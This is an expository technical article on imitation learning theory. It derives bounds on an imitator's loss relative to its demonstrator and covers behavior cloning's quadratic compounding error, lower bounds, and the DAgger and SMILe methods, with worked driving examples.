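# Performance bounds relative to the demonstrator in imitation learning

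## What it means to bound an imitator by its demonstrator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns a task by copying the recorded behavior of a demonstrator, usually a person and sometimes another program. Engineers use the method when a task is easier to show than to specify. A competent driver can record hours of good driving in a week, but it is very hard to write a formula that scores every possible drive correctly, weighing speed against comfort and pedestrian safety. Robotics and self-driving cars are the classic applications, and language models are a more recent one. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat a language model's training text as human demonstrations and the writing of each next word as an action.

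An imitator never receives a reward function, so the obvious standard for its performance is the demonstrator's. A family of theorems bounds how far the imitator can fall below that standard, and the bound shrinks as the imitator copies the demonstrator more accurately. The theorems hold whatever the goal of the task is, provided that the total reward in one run has a fixed limit.

### The decision process

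One example of an imitator is a program that learns to drive a commuter's route from recordings of the commuter driving it. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, describes the basic method, which is to record an expert and then fit a model that predicts the expert's actions from what the expert observed.

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, which here includes the car's position and speed, the surrounding traffic and the lights. The driver takes an action a, such as a steering angle with a certain pressure on the pedals. The next state follows, partly by chance, from the present state and action alone, and the odds are the same whoever drives. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The driver's policy is π_E and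 the program's is π̂. The horizon H is the number of decisions in one run, so a ten-minute trip with one decision per second has H = 600. A trajectory τ is the complete record of a run, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to a_H. Its probability under a policy π is a product in which the policy and the world take turns:

P_π(τ) = P(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_H|s_H)

Each step earns a reward, and G(τ) denotes the total over the trajectory. The one assumption about this total is that it lies between 0 and some number R. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, keep R separate from H, because a long task need not have a large reward. If the commute earns one point per second of safe driving, R is 600. If it earns a single point for arriving undamaged, R is 1 however long the road. (A reward that runs from −50 to 50 also fits, with R = 100, since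 adding a constant changes every policy's total equally.) The performance of a policy is its expected total reward:

J(π) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) · G(τ)

### Two gaps, of which the theorems bound one

Let π* be the best policy possible for the task. The distance between it and the imitator splits into two parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_E)] + [J(π_E) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the demonstrator's shortfall, and the second is the learning error, also called the regret to the demonstrator. Suppose the reward is one point for an undamaged arrival, and that ideal driving would earn it on 99% of trips, the driver on 95%, and the program on 92%. The program's average reward is then 0.07 below the ideal, of which 0.04 is the driver's shortfall and 0.03 is learning error.

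The theorems concern the 0.03 gap between the imitator and the demonstrator. More recordings of the same driver cannot reduce the 0.04 gap between the demonstrator and the best possible policy, because that driver fails on 5% of trips. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, set the goal as a policy at least as good as the expert's, and point out that this is less demanding than the usual reinforcement learning goal of maximizing reward. Foster and colleagues stress that their "expert" is an arbitrary policy that need not be optimal. Any conclusion about the best possible policy requires a separate assumption about the demonstrator. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) explicitly assumes that the demonstrator's value is within a small ε_E of the optimum.

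Learning error has several sources. One is finite data. The n recorded commutes contain only some of the situations a driver can meet, and if none took place in fog, the program has to guess what the driver does in fog. Another is a limited policy class. Training searches a set of candidate policies, and the driver's policy may lie outside it. Sriraman and colleagues mention a human demonstrator with more sensory input than the robot learning from them. Similarly, if a driver pulls over on hearing a siren, a program without a microphone cannot learn that habit, however many recordings there are.

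Syed and Schapire separate these two sources in their formulas. The error of the learned rule is at most ε* + ε, where ε* is the error of the best rule in the set and ε can be made small with enough data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for whole trajectories. They take the imitator's distance from the demonstrator and subtract the smallest distance that any candidate achieves.

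Training can also fall short if the optimizer stops before it reaches the best candidate, and longer training cannot always fix this. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, 2025) shows that, for a simple class of sequence models, no computationally efficient algorithm can keep its error within a sub-polynomial factor of the best candidate's, that is, one that grows more slowly than any power of H.

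### Why the reward can stay unknown

One can bound a loss of reward without knowing the reward because G depends only on the trajectory. If two policies produce nearly the same trajectories with nearly the same frequencies, there is little difference between them for any reward function to measure.

Total variation distance makes "nearly the same" precise. For two probability distributions P and Q it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event, which equals half the summed absolute differences:

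TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ_τ |P(τ) − Q(τ)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they have no outcome in common. If the distance between the driver's trips and the program's is 0.04, then the probability of any event on a trip, such as a collision or the car braking hard twice before the bridge, differs by at most four percentage points between the driver and the program.

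The bound on reward takes a few lines. Write P_E and P̂ for the trajectory distributions of the driver and the program. By the definition of J,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) = Σ_τ [P_E(τ) − P̂(τ)] · G(τ)

Let A be the set of trajectories that are more probable under the driver than under the program. Outside A every term of the sum is zero or negative, because G is never negative, so leaving those terms out can only raise the total. Inside A every difference is positive, so replacing G by its maximum R can only raise it further. What remains is R · [P_E(A) − P̂(A)], which is R times the total variation distance. The same steps with the driver and the program exchanged limit the difference in the other direction. Together they give

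|J(π_E) − J(π̂)| ≤ R · TV(P_E, P̂)

The argument used only the range of G. As a numerical example, suppose the commute has only three possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Driver | Program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives on time | 0.90 | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| Arrives late | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Scrapes another car | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.04. A commuter who values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.94 from the driver and 0.905 from the program, a loss of 0.035. A commuter who cares only about punctuality loses exactly 0.04. A body shop that profits from scraped cars does better with the program by 0.03. The limit of 0.04 holds for all three, even though they value the outcomes differently. If the values span a range of R = 600 points instead of 1, the limit is 24 points.

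The punctual commuter's case also shows that the inequality is tight, since a reward of R on the set A and 0 elsewhere always makes the two sides equal. An imitator is therefore safe under every bounded reward only if it is close to the demonstrator in total variation. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the two conditions are equivalent, up to a constant factor, for average reward per step in a task that runs indefinitely. The relevant distribution there is over single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. Closeness in that distribution can be less demanding, because the order of events doesn't affect the total when rewards add up step by step. For such rewards, *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) bounds the loss by the distance between the frequencies with which the two policies visit each state-action pair.

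This reasoning is simple, and Foster and colleagues remark that their main theorem would be trivial if it used total variation. The hard part is showing that training makes the distance small. A program can predict the driver's actions well on recorded trips and still drive badly, because its small mistakes carry it into positions not in the recordings. The report on the CARLA experiment therefore treats low prediction error on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. How fast the distance grows with H depends on the training method.

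A second measure, the KL divergence, connects the distance to quantities that training can reach. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over outcomes from the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_τ P(τ) · log[P(τ)/Q(τ)]

Unlike total variation it is not symmetric, and it is infinite if P ever produces something to which Q gives probability zero. Its great convenience is that it splits into steps. In the ratio P_E(τ)/P̂(τ), the factors that describe the world are the same above and below the line, so they cancel, and only the policies remain:

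KL(P_E‖P̂) = E_{π_E} [ Σ_h KL(π_E(·|s_h) ‖ π̂(·|s_h)) ]

The expectation is over states from the driver's own trips, which are the states in the recordings. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* defines the divergence between two policies as this sum. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2), so |J(π_E) − J(π̂)| ≤ R · √(KL/2). This bound is looser than the one using TV directly. In the three-trajectory example, the KL divergence is about 0.013 with natural logarithms, which limits TV to 0.081, while the true distance is 0.04.

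### The same bound as a ceiling

Because the inequality uses an absolute value, it bounds the imitator's performance from above as well as below. With R = 1, a distance of 0.04 and a driver who succeeds on 95% of trips, the program succeeds on between 91% and 99% of trips. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses the absolute gap throughout and notes that the one-sided bound follows easily from it. Most readers want only the lower bound, but the upper bound guarantees that a faithful copy of a reckless driver is also reckless. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) attributes this limit to design, since an imitator is meant to replicate the expert and not, in general, to outperform it.

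Yet some imitators do outperform the people they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in human chess games. Two networks, one trained only on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, reached a rating of about 1500. They did so at a sampling temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays its most probable move instead of choosing among moves in the proportions it learned. This amounts to a majority vote among the players, which removes blunders that only a few of them would make. Because the resulting policy is no longer close to the players' distribution, the inequality allows it to do much better than they do, but also much worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network that exactly reproduces the average of its experts never beats the best of them, in a setting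 where every expert is equally likely to answer each question. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues connect to a lack of diversity in its data.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, reproduced the voting effect with 100 simulated experts who each had only 20% of the facts right. The model trained on their writing answered over 80% of queries correctly when it gave its most probable answer, but its accuracy stayed near the experts' level when it sampled at the learned proportions. They also describe how a model can beat every individual by copying the text faithfully, with no change to sampling. If lawyers write mostly about law and cryptographers mostly about cryptography, their combined text is better across all subjects than what any one of them could produce. The bound still holds, because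 the demonstrator in the theorem is the whole mixture of writers, each weighted by how often they write on the subject at hand.

Developers who want a system to go well beyond its demonstrator usually train it to maximize a score instead of matching the demonstrations. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) argues that the quality and coverage of human driving logs limit the systems that imitate them. It instead trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error toward higher reward, in simulated traffic built from real logs. With an added search over actions at test time, the policy reached a mean score of 93.57 on the nuPlan driving benchmark, and it scored above a replay of the recorded human drives on all three test splits. A camera-only planner then learned to imitate this policy's trajectories, so its demonstrator was a machine.

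No imitation theorem limits how far the reinforcement-trained policy may depart from human driving. It could therefore drive better than the humans in the logs, but the argument for using it depends on the score. If the score omits something that human drivers attend to, the policy can gain points while driving worse, with no bound on its distance from a demonstrator to limit the loss. For an imitator, that distance limits the loss under any bounded reward, including rewards that nobody has managed to write down.

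## Behavior cloning and the error that grows with the square of the task's length

Behavior cloning is the most direct way to bring an imitator close to its demonstrator, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach to learning from demonstrations. It treats imitation as supervised learning, in which a program fits examples with known answers. For the commuter's program, every second of every recorded trip is one example, with the state as the question and the driver's action as the answer. Training has three steps:

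1. Record n runs of the demonstrator, which gives n × H pairs of a state and an action.
2. Choose a set Π of candidate policies, such as every possible setting of a neural network's weights.
3. Search Π for the policy that disagrees with the recorded actions least often.

The program then drives alone, with no further help from the driver.

The theory is simplest for a deterministic demonstrator, one that always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The imitator's error rate ε is the probability that it chooses a different action, averaged over the H steps:

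ε = (1/H) Σ_h P_{π_E}[π̂(s_h) ≠ π_E(s_h)]

The subscript π_E means the states come from the demonstrator's own runs. An error rate of 0.001 is one wrong action per thousand decisions, as long as the program encounters only situations the driver gets into.

### The theorem and its proof

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this error rate into a limit on lost reward. If the reward at every step lies between 0 and 1, then

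J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ H²ε

In the proof, the driver and the program start the same trip in two identical copies of the world. Random events turn out the same way in both, so the same actions lead to the same traffic and lights. As long as the program chooses the same actions as the driver, both cars stay in the same state, which is one the driver reaches. The trips can diverge only at the program's first mistake.

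Let ε_h be the probability of a disagreement at step h of the driver's trip. The probability of at least one disagreement on the trip is at most the sum ε₁ + … + ε_H, which equals Hε by the definition of ε. On a trip without a disagreement, the program earns what the driver earns. On any other trip, it loses at most H points relative to the driver, because the driver earns at most H and the program at least 0. The expected loss is therefore at most Hε × H.

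The first half of this argument shows that the total variation distance between the driver's trajectories and the program's is at most Hε. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, the loss is therefore at most R · Hε. When every step can earn a point, R can be as large as H, which gives a bound of H²ε. One factor of H counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other comes from R. If the only reward is a single point for arriving undamaged, R is 1 and the bound is Hε.

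The proof assumes the worst possible loss at every step after the first mistake, because by then the car may be drifting toward the shoulder, where the driver never goes, and ε does not measure how the program acts there. Ordinary supervised learning avoids this problem by assuming that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. Ross and Bagnell point out that imitation breaks this assumption, because a learned policy influences which states come later. One mistake can lead to more, which is why the growth of the loss is known as compounding error.

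### What one mistake can cost

On a task with 100 steps worth one point each, a perfect demonstrator earns 100 points. With ε = 0.001, the theorem limits the learner's loss to 100² × 0.001 = 10 points. The actual loss depends on the consequences of a mistake.

If a mistake costs only its own step, after which the imitator is back where the demonstrator would have been, the expected loss is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Now suppose that a mistake ruins every later step, as when a car goes into a ditch, and that mistakes are equally likely at every step. The first one falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). It costs that step and all the later ones, H − t + 1 points in total, so the expected loss is

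Σ_t (H − t + 1) · ε(1−ε)^(t−1) ≈ 4.9

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this sum to explain informally why the loss grows with the square of the task's length. At the same error rate, the loss is about 49 times as large as when mistakes were harmless.

The sum is only about half of the theorem's limit, because a mistake halfway through a run leaves the first half of the reward intact. The loss can reach the full 10 points if the mistakes come early. For example, an imitator that errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never again also has an average error rate of 0.001. If that error ruins the run, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

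| Effect of a mistake | Loss at ε = 0.001 | Loss at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs its own step only | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ruins all later steps; equally likely at each step | 4.9 | 37 |
| Ruins the run; happens only at the first step | 10 | 100 |
| Limit in the theorem | 10 | 100 |

An imitator that copies 99% of actions correctly (ε = 0.01) on a 100-step task may lose as little as one point, but the theorem only limits its loss to 100 points, which is everything the demonstrator earns. The theorem gives no guarantee whenever ε is at least 1/H.

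Longer tasks need still greater accuracy. On the ten-minute commute, with H = 600, the bound already guarantees nothing at one mistake in 600 decisions. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of the 600 available points requires Hε to be at most 0.01, which allows one mistake in 60,000 decisions, or one every 100 trips.

### Why the square is tight

A cleverer proof cannot remove the square from a theorem that uses only ε and the range of the reward. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, report two examples that show this. One comes from Ross and Bagnell's earlier paper. Converted from costs to rewards, its imitator earns

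J(π̂) = (1 − Hε) · J(π_E)

An imitator earns this amount if it matches the demonstrator with probability 1 − Hε and earns nothing otherwise. When the demonstrator earns the maximum of H, the loss is exactly H²ε, as in the third row of the table.

The other example, published by Matti Kääriäinen in 2006, concerns a program that labels the items of a sequence one by one and uses each label to predict the next. Suppose that the labels are 0 or 1, and that the program gets a label wrong with probability ε when it knows the correct previous one. In use it has only its own previous label. After one error it starts from a wrong label, so the next label is wrong too, unless a second error happens to reverse the first. If p_t is the probability that label t is wrong, then

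p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − ε) + (1 − p_{t−1})ε

Starting from p₀ = 0 and adding up over the sequence gives the expected number of wrong labels:

H/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)] / (4ε)

For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is about 4.7 errors. A program that always saw the correct previous label would average 0.1. A reply to the blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?* explains that the formula grows roughly as ½εH² for short sequences and levels off near H/2 for long ones, because the propagating errors begin to cancel each other.

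Tasks without a fixed end have the same problem. In these tasks, theorists usually discount later rewards by a factor of γ < 1 per step, so 1/(1−γ) replaces the horizon. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* proves that the loss is at most 2R_max/(1−γ)² times the average total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions on the demonstrator's states, where R_max is the largest absolute reward for one step.

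*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* gives a small example that comes very close to this limit. A single choice at the start leads to one of two states, and the run stays there. One state gives +1 per step and the other gives −1. The demonstrator picks the better state with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.85. At γ = 0.99, the imitator scores 9.9 points lower than the demonstrator on average, and the limit is 10.

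### From error rates to numbers of demonstrations

The error rate depends on n, the number of recorded demonstrations. Foster and colleagues give the standard result for a finite set Π that contains the demonstrator's policy. With high probability, the error rate is at most about log|Π|/n, so the loss is at most about H² · log|Π|/n. Longer runs supply more examples but don't necessarily lower the error rate, because the examples within a run depend on one another. For instance, a foggy commute supplies 600 recorded decisions but only one sample of the day's weather.

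Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how many demonstrations are needed in the most basic setting. The task has a finite number |S| of states, the demonstrator is deterministic, and the correct action in a state may differ from one time step to the next. With behavior cloning, the imitator copies the demonstrator's action for every combination of state and step in the recordings and acts arbitrarily for the others. It can therefore make mistakes only on combinations that the recordings lack.

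Suppose that the demonstrator is in a certain state at a certain step with probability p. All n recordings miss this combination with probability (1−p)^n, so it adds at most p(1−p)^n to the expected error at that step. The product is small for common states, because the recordings almost certainly contain them, and also for very rare ones, because the imitator hardly ever meets them. It is largest when p is about 1/n, and even there it never exceeds 4/(9n). Adding up over the states gives an expected error rate of at most 4|S|/(9n), and Ross and Bagnell's theorem turns this into

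J(π_E) − E[J(π̂)] ≤ (4/9) · |S|H²/n

The expectation on the left is over the random choice of demonstrations. With 52 states and 100 steps, it takes about 23,000 recorded runs to reduce the error rate to 0.001 and the limit on the loss to 10 points. For a task twice as long, the same limit requires four times as many runs.

### A lower bound for every learner

The examples showing that the bound is tight do not settle whether a better learning method could avoid this quadratic growth. Ross and Bagnell's example assumes an imitator with error rate ε but does not address how training would produce one. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that behavior cloning has no loss on this example after a single demonstration.

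They therefore designed a family of tasks that is hard for every learner. One state is bad, and a run that enters it stays there until the end and earns nothing more. Every other state has one correct action at each step, chosen at random and independently of the others. The correct action earns one point, and the next state is drawn from the same distribution as the starting state. Any wrong action leads straight to the bad state. The demonstrator always takes the correct action and earns H points.

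The distribution of states makes the recordings as unhelpful as possible. It gives |S| − 2 rare states a probability of 1/(n+1) each and the remaining probability to one common state. At any given step, a given rare state is absent from all n recordings more than a third of the time. A learner that reaches one of these missing states can only guess, since the correct action there is unrelated to the correct actions elsewhere. With two actions, half of the guesses lead to the bad state.

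The square comes from adding up the risk over a run. The chance of meeting a missing state at any one step is on the order of |S|/n, so the chance of meeting one in the first half of the run is on the order of |S|H/n, as long as this is well below 1. A wrong guess there loses at least H/2 points. Every learner therefore loses at least |S|H²/n points on some task in the family, up to a constant factor. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with |S|, H and n, but their constants differ. For 52 states, 100 steps and 23,000 runs, the lower bound is about 1 point and the upper bound about 10. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) still gives H²/n as the tight rate for this tabular setting.

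The lower bound holds even for a learner that can practice during training and ask the demonstrator for the correct action in every state it visits. On these tasks, a learner that departs from the demonstrator's action falls into the bad state and learns nothing more in that run. It therefore does best to follow the demonstrator at every step, which gives it the same kind of data as n ordinary demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that methods that use such queries cannot improve on behavior cloning in the worst case. The construction relies on mistakes that nobody can undo, so queries can still help on tasks with good recoverability, where the demonstrator could take over after a wrong action and lose little.

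Knowing how the world responds to actions does help. For a learner with an accurate simulator, Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm that splits the demonstrations into two halves. It copies the demonstrator on every state in the first half. For the remaining states, it uses the simulator to choose actions so that runs through them visit each state as often as such runs do in the second half. The loss is then at most of the order of |S|H^(3/2)/n, which is smaller by a factor of √H, or 10 when H = 100. They also prove that no learner with a simulator can do better than |S|H/n in the worst case. In their example, the run never leaves its starting state, so a learner that starts in an unfamiliar state has to guess the correct action at every step.

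The quadratic growth in these results also depends on the learner using a separate policy for each time step. Foster and colleagues showed that it disappears for deterministic demonstrators when the learner uses one policy for all steps and trains with a logarithmic loss.

### What the bound assumes

Ross and Bagnell's theorem rests on few assumptions. The reward at each step must lie between 0 and 1, but it can be unknown, as in any bound based on total variation. The bound scales with the width of the reward range, so if rewards span 50 points, the bound is 50 · H²ε. The set of candidate policies does not have to contain the demonstrator's, because ε already includes the error from any mismatch. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell add that ε can be a smoother measure of error, provided that it is never smaller than the rate of disagreement. The proof above is for a deterministic demonstrator, but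 Rajaraman and colleagues replace the rate of disagreement with a total variation distance, which extends the theorem to demonstrators who act partly at random.

Because the theorem measures error on the demonstrator's states, an engineer can estimate ε without letting the imitator drive. The estimate has to come from recordings not used in training. In the tabular setting, for example, the imitator makes no mistakes on its training data, however few demonstrations it has. Testing on whole runs is most useful, since the proof depends on the probability of at least one mistake in a run. If the imitator agrees with the demonstrator at every step of 300 new recorded runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of runs contain a disagreement. The expected loss is then at most 1% of the maximum reward.

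The theorem doesn't require a good demonstrator. A perfect copy of a demonstrator who averages 40 points out of 100 also averages 40, even if a better policy could earn 95.

In practice, behavior cloning often works much better than the worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) offers one explanation: if the candidate policies include the demonstrator's, ε falls to zero with unlimited data, so no error remains to compound. It also reports, from theory and experiments, that the imitation learning benchmarks common at the time were of this easy kind. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that compounding error is harmless on tasks where the imitator cannot represent the demonstrator exactly.

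## DAgger and other methods that query the demonstrator during training

Behavior cloning can do so much worse than the driver because the program trains on states the driver reaches but has to act in states it reaches itself. The remedy is to train the program on its own states. The program drives the car while the driver sits alongside with a dummy steering wheel and shows, at every moment, what they would do. If the car drifts toward the shoulder, the data include the driver's correction, which recordings of careful driving would lack.

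DAgger and similar methods require a demonstrator who can answer queries during training, whereas behavior cloning needs only recordings. With these queries, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to the task's length instead of its square, provided that the demonstrator could recover from the imitator's mistakes.

### A bound from swapping one step at a time

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved the central result. It concerns any policy that makes few errors on its own states, whatever method produced it. The error rate looks almost the same as before, but the probability now refers to the imitator's runs:

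ε = (1/H) Σ_t P_π̂[π̂(s_t) ≠ π_E(s_t)]

The other ingredient is recoverability. Let Q_E(s, a) be the expected reward from state s onward if the car takes action a there and the driver handles everything afterwards. Recoverability, u, is the largest value of

Q_E(s, π_E(s)) − Q_E(s, a)

over all actions and all states that the imitator reaches. If the commute earns one point per second of safe driving, and the driver needs at most two seconds to correct any swerve, u is 2.

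The proof compares a series of hybrid trips. Let π^(t) be the policy in which the program chooses the first t actions and the driver chooses the rest. Then π^(0) is the driver alone and π^(H) is the program alone, and the total loss is the sum of the losses from moving the handover back one step at a time:

J(π_E) − J(π̂) = Σ_t [J(π^(t−1)) − J(π^(t))]

Take one term of this sum. In both hybrids the program drives until step t − 1, so both arrive at step t with the same distribution of states, and it is the program's own distribution. In both, the driver takes over after step t. They differ only in who acts at step t. If the program and the driver would choose the same action there, nothing changes. If they would choose differently, the swap costs at most u. Each term is therefore at most u times the probability of a disagreement at step t, and adding up the H terms gives

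J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ uHε

For u = 2, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 points, compared with 10 points for behavior cloning. The gap widens with longer tasks, because doubling H doubles this bound but quadruples the one for behavior cloning.

| Limit on the loss, H = 100 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| uHε with u = 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| uHε with u = 20 | 2 | 20 |
| uHε with u = 100 | 10 | 100 |
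| H²ε (behavior cloning) | 10 | 100 |

The comparison assumes that two different error rates are equal. Behavior cloning's ε is measured on the driver's trips, and a program with an error rate of 0.001 on those trips may make errors much more often on its own trips.

### When the demonstrator cannot recover

On a road along a cliff, a single steering error at the start loses all 100 points, because no driver can recover a car that has gone over the edge. In this case u equals H, so uHε equals H²ε.

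At an error rate of 0.001 per step, the actual loss can still be the 4.9 points calculated earlier for mistakes that ruin every later step. Labels from the program's own trips cannot reduce it, because the driver has nothing useful to teach at the bottom of the cliff. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) proves more generally that when u is of order H, an error rate of κ in a single state can cause a loss of order κH², even with interactive feedback. To keep the loss growing only linearly on such tasks, the learner's error rate must fall as the horizon grows.

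In many tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell note that u stays constant as H grows if the demonstrator can return to its usual situations within a few steps. This is plausibly true of highway driving at a moderate distance from other cars, and of typing a sentence with a working delete key.

### Forward training and SMILe

The bound requires a low error rate on the states the imitator visits, but those states depend on the imitator, so nobody can collect them before training it. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods to address this problem.

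Forward training uses a separate policy for every time step. The policy for step 1 learns from the driver's actions in the starting states. The program then runs that policy, the driver labels the states it leads to, and the policy for step 2 learns from those labels. Each policy trains on exactly the states it will face, because the policies that produce those states are already final. The method achieves the uHε bound, but a ten-minute commute with one decision per second requires 600 policies, and training can't stop before the last one is finished.

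SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) gradually replaces the demonstrator with learned policies. At first the demonstrator makes every decision. In each round, a new policy learns to copy the demonstrator on the states that the current mixture visits, then takes over a fraction α of the demonstrator's remaining decisions. After n rounds the demonstrator's share is (1 − α)^n, which for α = 0.1 is about 12% after 20 rounds. The final policy drops the demonstrator and picks at random among the learned policies at every step. Some of the early policies are poor, which can make the final policy unstable. The performance guarantee also needs on the order of H² log H rounds, where H is the number of steps in the task, or about 46,000 rounds for a 100-step task.

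### DAgger step by step

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, produces a single policy for all time steps:

1. The driver makes some trips, and a first policy learns from them as in behavior cloning.
2. The current policy drives, and the car records the states it reaches.
3. The driver labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones.
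5. A new policy learns from the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

After N rounds, the engineer keeps the policy whose actions best match the driver's on new trips taken by that policy. It may not be the last policy trained.

In the early rounds, a poorly trained program may spend most of its trips in situations that a better one would never get into. DAgger therefore has an optional parameter β_i, the driver's share of the decisions in round i:

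π_i = β_i π_E + (1 − β_i) π̂_i

As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, this formula means that at each step the car carries out either the driver's action or the program's, chosen at random, rather than an average of the two steering angles. Setting β₁ = 1 makes the first round an ordinary set of demonstrations. After that, β can drop straight to zero or shrink gradually, for example by half each round.

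In DAgger, β is the probability that the demonstrator, rather than the learner, chooses the action at a given step. The average of β over all rounds has to approach zero, because the learner reaches different states when it shares control than when it acts alone. Even a small β matters on a long task. With β = 0.01 and a horizon of H = 100 steps, about 63% of trajectories contain at least one action by the demonstrator.

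### Why the rounds add up to a guarantee

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used a result from online learning, the study of predictions made in rounds against a changing target, to show that DAgger eventually reaches a low error rate on its own states. This needed proof because each new policy visits new states, where it might make new mistakes, and the process could in principle repeat forever.

In round i, an online learner commits to a policy π̂_i. It then receives a loss function ℓ_i, which can differ from every earlier one, and pays ℓ_i(π̂_i). Its average regret is the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight:

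(1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π̂_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π) ≤ γ_N

This regret is separate from the regret to the demonstrator, which is measured in reward. A learner is "no-regret" if γ_N goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Follow-the-leader, which always picks the policy that would have done best on all past rounds together, is no-regret when the losses are strongly convex. Such losses curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so one more round of data moves the lowest point of the total loss only slightly.

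For DAgger, let ℓ_i(π) be the error of policy π on the states that round i's policy visits. With β = 0, the loss that π̂_i pays is then exactly its error on its own states, the quantity in the uHε bound. Retraining on all the collected data is follow-the-leader. Let ε_N stand for the second term above, the error of the best policy in hindsight. The no-regret property implies that the policies' own-state errors average at most ε_N + γ_N, so at least one of the N policies does at least that well. For that policy, the swap argument gives

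J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ uH(ε_N + γ_N)

With strongly convex losses, γ_N shrinks about as fast as 1/N. After roughly uH rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, uHγ_N is at most a constant, so the bound becomes uHε_N + O(1).

With u = 2 and H = 100, this takes on the order of 200 rounds. The O(1) term doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it may well exceed the 0.2 points that uHε_N contributes at ε_N = 0.001. Running ten times as many rounds cuts the O(1) term to roughly a tenth.

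These counts also assume unlimited trips in every round. With only a few trips per round, the basic analysis requires on the order of u²H² rounds, or 40,000 in the example. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell expect that a finer analysis would require far fewer. Neural networks generally do not have convex losses, so the no-regret property is an additional assumption for them.

Foster and colleagues show that if a finite set Π contains the demonstrator's policy, DAgger's loss after n labeled runs is at most about uH · log|Π|/n, compared with a bound of H² · log|Π|/n for standard behavior cloning.

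### What ε_N measures

Written out, the error in DAgger's guarantee is

ε_N = min_{π∈Π} (1/N) Σ_i E_{s∼π_i}[ℓ(s, π)]

It is the lowest average loss ℓ that any single candidate policy can achieve on the pooled states from all N rounds, where ℓ is smooth and at least as large as the rate of disagreement with the demonstrator.

ε_N can exceed behavior cloning's ε because the pool is harder to fit. A driver's commutes are mostly smooth driving in the middle of a lane, and a simple steering rule may copy 99.9% of those decisions. The pool also contains skids, bad angles and near misses from the early rounds, and a rule that handles these correctly may do worse on the ordinary road. If the best candidate errs on 1% of the pool, ε_N is at least 0.01, and uHε_N is at least 2 points instead of 0.2. A value of 2 is still below behavior cloning's 10. Since H/u = 50, DAgger has the better bound in this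 example if ε_N is less than 50 times ε, ignoring the O(1) term.

A variant called DAgger by coaching tries to reduce this error by making the labels easier to learn. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a coach that replaces the demonstrator's action with a "hope action", which is only slightly worse and is closer to what the learner would already do. The guarantee has the same form, but the error is measured against the coach's actions.

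### The experiments of 2011

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a linear controller that saw only a shrunken image of the screen steered a kart around a track floating in space. A human player supplied the correct steering. Each round was one lap and produced about 1,000 labeled images.

With behavior cloning, the kart fell off the track just as often when the human demonstrated more laps. The laps were nearly identical, so they contained almost no examples of recovering from mistakes. SMILe's controller still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds of training, while DAgger's almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

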